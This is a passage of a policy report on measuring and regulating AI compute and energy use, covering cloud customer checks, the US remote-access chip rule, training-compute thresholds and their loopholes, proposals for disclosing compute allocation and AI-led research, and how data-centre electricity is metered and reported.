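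The checks also roughly indicate what the computing is for. An operator can ask a customer to declare its line of business and intended work, then compare the declaration with company registers and annual reports. If a biology laboratory used far more computing than its research would explain, the operator would have reason to ask why. Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison "low", since a front company can choose a line of business that fits heavy computing. They add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much compute. A threshold based on volume would miss those customers whatever they declared.

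Amazon had no duty to make such checks in the Shenzhen University case. Executive Order 14110 was meant to require them for foreign customers. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required US cloud operators to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in 2024. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the rule was still a proposal that December, and the department was considering updating it before the Biden administration left office. The executive order was revoked the next month.

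Export law offered another route, but BIS had long kept cloud services outside it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls are meant to stop.

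The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that it would lead to more know-your-customer duties.

### The rule of November 2026

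The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted through its existing controls on chips. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The most important of those countries is China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

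"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 such chips, or about 300 chips that are two and a half times as fast. The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier calculation come to 160 million TPP, more than 13 times the threshold.

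TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the chips run. At 40% utilisation, 750 of these chips would do about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in a week and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year, and would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore applies to customers much smaller than the developers of the largest models, which fits a rule meant to restrict both training and running advanced models.

A limit on speed also means the operator doesn't have to measure how heavily a customer uses its chips. If a customer has rented 900 identifiable chips, the operator multiplies 900 by each chip's TPP. The calculation is harder when customers share hardware. A Chinese company that sends prompts to a hosted model may use a fraction of several thousand chips, and the operator would have to convert that use into an equivalent share of the chips' speed. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to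 consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the listed countries separate from their other computing. This would simplify the calculation as well as reduce the legal risk.

An exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers, depends on what the customer is doing, and telemetry may not be enough to determine that. The classifiers described above distinguish training, inference and other computing, but recommender systems also have to be trained. To apply the exception, an operator would probably have to accept the customer's word, inspect the customer's software, or ask an auditor to inspect it.

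### What an exporter can know

The licence requirement applies at first to the exporter (the chip maker or reseller) and depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 5,000 accelerators and says its customers are European manufacturers. The seller can check who owns the company, ask for its contracts and question an order that doesn't fit its business. Six months later, the company rents 1,000 of the chips to the subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The chips haven't moved, so a location check doesn't reveal the rental, and the seller has no record of it.

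If a data centre starts to provide computing above the limit after the export, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule appeared has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

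The operator has the information and a duty to report it, but it also has a motive to keep quiet, because it could lose a large customer by answering correctly. If the operator is a foreign company with no other business in the United States, the main threat it faces is losing future chips, which gives exporters some power over it. NVIDIA, for example, already requests customer lists from neoclouds and could require an up-to-date list before the next delivery. The list would still need checking, because the operator writes it.

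Avellar and Grunewald propose a "compute provisioning audit" as a check. The operator would use its allocation logs, billing records and telemetry to calculate each customer's FLOP, compare the total with the accelerator-hours it billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The proposal predates the November rule and was meant for use if the United States limited how much compute foreign operators could sell. They rate the audit "medium" in effectiveness and "relatively invasive", and suggest using it only for heavy users in high-risk countries.

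The audit would need one change to fit the rule, because it counts total FLOP over a period while the rule limits the speed available to a customer. A customer that rents 2,000 chips for one month is well over the limit of about 750, but its use averages only 333 chips over a six-month report. Operators should also report the largest number of chips each customer held at any one time, by chip model, with the dates. They can take this figure from their allocation logs without revealing anything about the customer's code or data.

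This control does not cover customers headquartered in the United States or Europe, however many chips they rent. A safety regulator would need another rule to get figures on them. Heim and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2024, which would extend record-keeping to domestic customers whose compute reached the level needed for the most advanced models.

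## How much compute goes into a model and into a developer's own research

The November 2026 rule on remote access limits how many chips a customer can use, while safety laws for AI models depend on the total compute that went into one model. Only the developer can work out that total. A cloud operator can tell that a customer kept 10,000 accelerators busy for three months, but not whether they trained one model, five smaller ones, or one that the developer later discarded. If the developer used two clouds and its own data centre, no cloud operator has a record of all the hours.

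Telemetry is less useful for measuring how much compute goes into a model than for spotting a large training run, because much of the work behind a modern model looks like inference. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Generating those attempts is inference. So is running an older model to write synthetic data, which is artificial text for the new model to learn from. A classifier that sorts jobs into training and inference would count both as inference, and only the developer knows that the output went into a new model.

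### What counts as training

A total for one model therefore depends on a rule about what to include. Suppose a developer did the following work:

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the final model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| An earlier run that it abandoned | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

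If a law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, this model is covered only when the abandoned run counts.

The recitals of the EU AI Act, the explanatory passages before its articles, say that cumulative training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. They don't mention abandoned runs. If the developer starts again from scratch, the abandoned run probably doesn't count, because it added nothing to the new model's weights. If the developer continues from the old run's weights, the earlier compute is part of the new model's total. An inspector would need the developer's records to tell which happened. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies.

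### Two ways to count

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these obligations describe two ways for a developer to estimate its total compute. One starts from hardware time and uses the cloud operator's formula, but the developer can take utilisation from its training logs, whereas the operator has to guess it.

The other starts from the model's own operations. For each token, a standard language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight in the forward pass, which makes two operations. The backward pass adds about four more, which brings the total to six:

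FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights on each token, so the calculation includes only the active weights. Generating text during reinforcement learning or to make synthetic data involves no backward pass, so each generated token takes two operations per weight.

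The two methods can be used to check each other. If the chips peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP should take 6.25 million accelerator-hours, or 26 days on 10,000 chips. If the bills for the run show 9 million hours instead, then utilisation was nearer 28%, or the developer repeated work after crashes (which uses hardware time but doesn't appear in the formula), or some of the hours went to another job. Someone with the training logs could find out which.

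The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. This margin is sensible, but it is wide enough to matter near a threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, might have used 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The thresholds also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training reaches a threshold sooner on the same budget.

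### The thresholds, and what Anthropic disclosed

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

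Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, he wrote. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models and clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

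This is a serious problem for the 10²⁶ threshold. Legislators chose the number to pick out the most capable models, but one of the leading developers can now build such models without reaching it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

Anthropic had some reason to be frank about this. Since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, even though that would bring more of its own models under the rules, and the disclosure supports its argument. The disclosure also makes Anthropic look efficient. But it is less exact than a regulator would need, because "most" doesn't identify which models were above the line, and nobody outside the company has a figure for any one of them.

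### Why outsiders guessed too high

Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier estimated the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, revised his figures in the same thread. His method works backwards from what customers pay. Prices and likely profit margins suggest how much hardware each token uses, which suggests how many active weights the model has. He then assumes a ratio of training tokens to weights. Putting his numbers into the formula above gives:

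| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

To fit the new information, Nesov also had to assume 16-bit training instead of 8-bit, and less efficient use of the hardware. Each change is plausible, and together they lower the estimate by a factor of four, from well above the US threshold to below it. Only Anthropic knows whether the new assumptions are right. Nesov built his explanation to fit the disclosure, so it isn't independent evidence that the disclosure is accurate.

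He also reads "most" narrowly, as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well.

An earlier correction came in 2025, when Anthropic contacted a writer who had discussed Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog. The company said that it would not consider Sonnet 3.7 a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Outsiders therefore had good reason to expect a 10²⁶ FLOP model by 2026, but they couldn't see how quickly better training methods would reduce the need for that much compute.

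Better methods also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods available since then cut the compute needed to about a third. A new model of the same strength would then need 10²⁶ FLOP, right at the US threshold, and after one more improvement of that size it would need about 3 × 10²⁵, well below it. backslashN, who started the thread, concludes that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may have little time left, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. Nesov rightly replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, but nobody has a good estimate of that.

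### Measuring the model's skill at prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare a different number, the pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. He published OpenAI's figures and suggested that companies agree on limits and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

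Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. He agrees that loss tracks capability better than training compute does, but objects to basing a limit on it because it doesn't reflect anything that happens in reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

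Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond. A developer could easily make its loss look worse than it is, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by testing the model on badly formatted data, and it would have little to lose because customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that hit a limit on pretraining could also do more reinforcement learning on a smaller model instead. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because a mistake in the reward can teach the model bad behaviour.

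Compute is a more useful measure than Kaplan's post might suggest. It indicates what a model can do less well than the loss does, but it is harder to hide. Only the developer has a record of the loss, while every accelerator-hour also adds to the billing records of a cloud operator or an electricity company. A regulator might reasonably ask for both figures and trust the compute figure more.

### When the work happens after training

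All of these thresholds count only compute used up to the end of training. A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute to run it, through longer reasoning, many attempts at the same question, or a team of agents that check one another. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that training compute therefore no longer determines capability at the frontier. He estimates that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the US one.

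Ansari also draws on Pistillo and Villalobos's analysis of how developers can stay under a compute threshold. Besides heavy inference, they list fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Rules that add up compute across stages could in principle catch these three, provided the developer reports where its starting weights came from. These rules would miss heavy inference because it adds nothing to the training total. The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further and calls compute thresholds shortsighted, arguing that the link between compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not rise steadily with compute.

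Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points. Like Ansari, they reply that a threshold is an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and that other rules must deal with what happens after training.

Compute thresholds can give regulators months of notice that a large model is coming, because developers plan their compute budgets before training starts, while a capability test needs a finished model. This is a good reason to keep thresholds, but not to keep the line at 10²⁶. A threshold that misses frontier models defeats its purpose, while one set too low does much less harm, because a developer with an unremarkable model only has to show that it is unremarkable. On Nesov's revised guess, the Opus 4 models would still be about seven times above the EU's line.

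### Where the rest of the compute goes

Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and coding agents for their own staff, as well as for the final training run. If progress now comes mainly from better methods, the compute used to find those methods, which no threshold counts, matters more than the compute used to train any one model.

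Outsiders can roughly estimate each company's total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this for five developers and separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. These totals give little idea of how a developer divides its chips between customers and research.

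In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, propose that developers publish how they divide their compute. They want a way to verify that companies that promise to slow down have moved compute away from research. Their method has four steps.

Each company first logs every job it runs, with its GPU-hours, chip type and time. A research job also needs its owner, code and datasets, and links to any agents or further jobs it started. If an agent launched the job, the log has to identify that agent. For inference, the log records the model, the number of tokens, the account, and whether the output feeds back into training. It also keeps the conversation text, unless the customer has a zero data retention contract, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs.

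The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. The main distinction is between "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. Capabilities work includes algorithm experiments, data generation, the training of stronger models, and safety research that also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely. They think this is tolerable as long as nobody can do much capabilities research under another label.

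Their example of a company that has not slowed down looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen use made-up figures to show their reporting format, not to estimate any real developer's compute. In one example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, counting the traffic that feeds back into training. In their example of a company that has slowed down, that share is 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

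In the third step, the company publishes its split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, chip-conversion ratios, estimated error rate and any unresolved discrepancies. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen so that projects using more compute are more likely to be included. If 10% of the compute reported outside that category were really capabilities work, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would be about 45%. The sample helps only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

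In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about research run on compute outside the company's accounts and research given the wrong label, both of which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. With extra auditing measures, they claim, the error would be about 6% even when companies have reason to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 20% for capabilities research might really be at 26%, nearly a third more than it declared. The method could still distinguish a company that has slowed down from one at 66%. The 6% is a design target, since nobody has yet tried the method on a company with a reason to cheat.

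To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want the disclosure included in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in a company's financial filings, where misreporting brings real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves.

### How much of the research AI does

The split of compute doesn't show whether people or AI models are directing the research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models do most of its research may improve them faster than its staff can check them. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework came out while a government task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the federal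 government's relationship with developers. Two months earlier, ARI (2026) had published a blueprint asking for confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on the automation of AI research. The reports would focus on figures that an auditor can check and cover how well humans oversee the work. Companies would have four business days to report any material change.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures and gave a snapshot of each from inside the company: how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

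The share of research that AI performs is much harder to verify than a count of GPU-hours. Anthropic distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work in which AI leads, meaning it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take. Two honest reviewers could classify the same project differently. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

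METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's part in the research. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence. Outside readers, however, have to take those conclusions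 largely on trust.

The factor of two matters for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments, defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the same evidence shows that the company has already crossed it. METR's range runs from well below two to well above it, so the evidence allows either reading. For now, Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold, even though its own commitments depend on the answer.

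The same conflict of interest affects every figure in this part of the supply chain. A developer that counts a training run as abandoned may keep a model under a legal threshold, and one that labels an experiment as safety work may appear to keep a promise to slow down. Investors can also give developers a reason to overstate how much of their research is led by AI, since a high share makes a company look advanced. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

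No other layer of the supply chain can provide these figures in the developer's place, so the remedy has to be a change in what developers report. For each model, a developer should separately report the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and abandoned runs, counted by both methods, so that a regulator can apply its own rule about what to include. Developers should give their internal research figures to a government office in confidence, as ARI proposes. A company that fears helping its competitors would then have little reason to redact them.

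## Energy use

A large training run shows up on someone's electricity meter even if the developer never reports it. Ten thousand accelerators, with their servers and cooling, need about 12.6 megawatts (MW) continuously. A company that calls its training run an experiment or splits it between cloud providers still needs that power. Power readings can help identify training, as the telemetry experiments showed, but energy use also matters in itself.

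Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of world demand, according to *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025). The paper cites an International Energy Agency forecast of 945 TWh by 2030. Power lines take years to build, so planners rely on forecasts, and if these are wrong, households may pay for lines that nobody needs or face shortages. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring AI's use of resources, cites forecasts of yearly growth that differ by a factor of more than four.

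Even the current total for data centre energy use is an estimate. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the country's energy statistics, estimates that servers used 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. But it also says that no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use, according to Voltgrid News's *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

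### From the chip to the power line

Both the cloud operator and a customer who rents the whole machine can read the power sensor built into NVIDIA's accelerators. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), built-in sensors typically return averages, and NVIDIA's produce only about ten new values a second.

*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested the sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs against an external energy meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only a quarter of the running time. If a chip alternates between 700 watts for 50 milliseconds and 300 watts for the next 50, its true average is 500 watts, but a sensor that always measures during the busy half reads 700, and one that always measures during the quiet half reads 300. Steps such as repeating the work and shifting its timing reduced the error by 35% on average. Over months of varied work, many of these errors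 probably cancel out.

An external meter can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated one on the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter's error is at most 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range, or about 2 watts on a power supply drawing 1,000 with the paper's settings. The paper plots the chip sensor's reading, the meter's reading and the difference between them, which is mostly electricity that the chip sensor can't detect, such as what the server's processors, memory and fans use.

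The example below shows how much these omissions matter, assuming 10,000 accelerators that each draw 700 watts, the H100's rated maximum, for 90 days. It adds 50% for servers and networking, then 20% for cooling and power losses.

| Point of measurement | Who reads it | What it includes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sensors | Cloud operator, sometimes the customer | Accelerators only | 15.1 GWh |
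| Server and network power readings | Cloud operator | Also processors, memory, storage and switches | 22.7 GWh |
| Building meter | Whoever runs the building | Also cooling and power losses | 27.2 GWh |
| Utility meter | Electricity company | Only what the site buys from the grid | 27.2 GWh, minus any power generated on site |

The chips do the same work in every row, but the energy figure changes by 80% between the first row and the third. Fernandez and colleagues criticize developers for often reporting only GPU power, or using the chip's rated maximum instead of measuring. Using the rated maximum raises the figure and leaving out other equipment lowers it, so a reader can't tell whether the result is too high or too low. If the chips in the example averaged 560 watts, they would use 12.1 GWh instead of 15.1 GWh.

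Operators often summarise a site's energy overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. In the example it is 27.2 ÷ 22.7, or 1.2. Jhaveri and Palat point out that PUE doesn't measure how well the equipment uses its power. It can even get worse when a site becomes more efficient. If the operator installed servers that used 18 GWh instead of 22.7, while cooling and losses stayed at 4.5, the site would use less electricity but its PUE would rise to 1.25.

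Some cloud operators rent space in another company's building, so the landlord has the building's total energy use and the operator has the server readings. The utility's meter is the hardest to falsify, because the utility loses money if the reading is too low and the customer does if it is too high. But it doesn't record power generated on site, for example by gas turbines.

A utility bill is also a better starting point for estimating emissions than a company's own carbon figure. Jhaveri and Palat cite an analysis of Meta's data centres in 2022. Meta reported 273 tonnes of carbon dioxide after counting the clean-power credits it had bought, but a calculation based on the mix of power stations on its local grids gave more than 3.8 million tonnes for the same electricity. A regulator should therefore collect each data centre's location and electricity use in kilowatt-hours, and calculate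 the emissions itself.

### Assigning energy to a model or a prompt

A data center's electricity meter records one total for everything running in the building, from a training run to a bank's payroll system. To find how much energy one model used, someone has to combine the operator's allocation logs and server power readings with the developer's records of which jobs went into the model.

Suppose a developer rented machines that used 12 GWh while training a model, at a site with a PUE of 1.2. The model's share of the site's electricity is 14.4 GWh. If the developer could read only the chip sensors, it would report 8 GWh, on the earlier assumption about servers and networking. To report the full figure, it needs the server readings and the PUE from the operator. Somebody also has to decide who is responsible for the electricity used by idle machines the operator keeps in reserve.

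The energy used by a single prompt is harder to measure, because a server answers many at once. If a server draws 10 kilowatts while answering 20 prompts a second, each prompt uses 500 joules on average, or 0.14 watt-hours (Wh). If the same server draws 7 kilowatts at night while answering five prompts a second, each uses 0.39 Wh. The sensor measures only the server's total, so the developer or cloud operator that hosts the model has to divide it by the number of prompts or the number of tokens. Dividing by prompts assigns the same energy to a one-line question as to a request to summarise a book.

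Several developers published figures of this sort in 2025:

| Developer | What it measured | Result | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median text prompt in the Gemini apps | 0.24 Wh | Accelerators, processors, memory, idle reserve machines, cooling and power losses |
| OpenAI | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Mistral | A 400-token answer from its assistant | 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent and 45 ml of water | Life cycle, without the user's device; no energy figure |

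Google's figure comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, by Elsworth and colleagues, and OpenAI's from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Google's lower figure doesn't show that its service is more efficient, because it is a median and OpenAI's is an average, which a few very long answers can raise. Fernandez and colleagues also note that neither company's workload is clear enough for a comparison. The result also depends on what the measurement includes. Google's paper reports that counting only the active accelerators would have given 0.10 Wh, less than half the published figure.

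Mistral's numbers are even harder to compare with Google's. Google reported 0.26 ml of water per prompt, about 170 times less than Mistral, but it counted only the water that cools its data centres, while a life-cycle figure like Mistral's also covers water used elsewhere, such as at power stations. Fernandez and colleagues trace some of the largest disagreements over AI's water use to this choice of which water to count.

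The 2025 figures also describe a person typing a question and reading the answer. Jhaveri and Palat warned that energy per query would stop being a useful measure once people handed whole tasks to AI agents. An agent that calls a model 100 times to finish a task would use 24 Wh if each call used as much energy as Google's median prompt. Developers that host their own models should therefore report the total energy used for inference and the number of tokens processed, so that anyone can calculate an average. They could then add figures for typical tasks.

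### Counting the whole life of a model

Fernandez and colleagues argue that even a well-measured prompt is too narrow a unit, because it leaves out the cost of building the model and the chips. They propose life-cycle assessment, a method that engineers already use to add up a product's resources from raw materials to disposal. The analyst first chooses a unit of service, such as a batch of answers, and a boundary. Costs that come before the service, such as training, are then spread over all the units that the system ever produces:

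cost per unit = inference + manufacturing × (time in use ÷ hardware lifespan) + (experiments + training) ÷ lifetime number of units

The middle term charges a model for its share of the hardware's life. A 90-day run on chips that last four years takes on about 6% of the cost of making them. The last term depends heavily on how much people use the model. Suppose that training takes 27.2 GWh, as in the earlier example, and that experiments take the same again:

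| Prompts over the model's life | Training and experiments, per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54 Wh |
| 10 billion | 5.4 Wh |
| 100 billion | 0.54 Wh |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 Wh |

At Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, it would take about 230 billion prompts for answering to use more energy than building the model. In the researchers' example, the small open-weight model OLMo 2 7B, the energy per answer, including a share of the energy for building the model, depended strongly on total use until the model had answered tens of billions of times.

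The formula requires figures from several layers of the supply chain. The chip maker knows how much energy it took to make the chips, the cloud operator has the electricity readings, and the developer knows which experiments it ran. A developer that hosts its own model can count the answers the model gives, but it has to estimate the lifetime total until it retires the model. Nobody can count all the answers an open-weight model gives.

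The paper considers several objections. One is that better hardware will solve the problem, since the energy efficiency of computing historically doubled about every 1.6 years. The paper replies that people use more computing when it gets cheaper. That is plausible, but the dispute is about future demand and gives no reason to measure less. A better objection is that the largest models use nearly all their energy at one stage, so counting inference alone may be enough. But Meta and Google have reported that inference takes 70% and 60% of their AI power, which leaves 30% to 40% for other work, too much to ignore.

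The strongest objection is that companies keep the necessary data secret. Fernandez and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with averages and secondary sources. This is reasonable for a researcher comparing designs, but a regulator who did this would be relying on the estimates that reporting is supposed to replace. Fernandez and colleagues also say that practitioners can measure operational energy use with free tools such as NVIDIA's sensor software, although they criticise figures that cover only the GPU. A regulator would do better to collect each part of the formula from the layer of the supply chain that can measure it than to ask a developer for one life-cycle total.

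### What the law asks, and whom

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report every year to a European database if their site has at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. They report the site's total electricity use, the share used by computing equipment, and water use, among other things. The Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators hold the building meter, so their electricity figures should be accurate, but the figures don't show how much of the electricity went to AI.

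The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption" and provide the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers of open-weight models are exempt if the model is free and open source and doesn't pose systemic risk.

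The Act is right to involve the developer, but a developer that rents its chips doesn't control the energy meters, and the Act doesn't require the cloud operator to share its readings. If a developer can't estimate its training energy because a compute or hardware provider hasn't supplied the data, the reporting form in the EU's voluntary code of practice lets it state what is missing.

The Act also lets a developer that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from the compute. The estimate gives the public a rough idea of the environmental impact, but it can't be used to check the compute figure because it is calculated from that figure. Developers should have to state whether they measured their energy use or calculated it.

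US utilities already report their electricity sales to EIA on Form 861, but the form divides them only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers, according to EIA. Sales to data centres are therefore grouped with sales to shops and offices. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will require utilities to report electricity sold to data centres separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Congress passed the act on 1 December 2026, and President Trump signed it two days later (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). Utilities have reliable meters and little reason to understate their sales, but their figures will still leave out electricity generated on site.

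EIA has also proposed surveying the data centres themselves. Form EIA-872 would begin in 2027 and cover sites designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the definition includes cooling and backup power, and counts buildings that share these systems as one site. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year at a total cost of about $1.16 million. At roughly $830 and nine hours of work per site, the burden is small for a company with a megawatt of servers.

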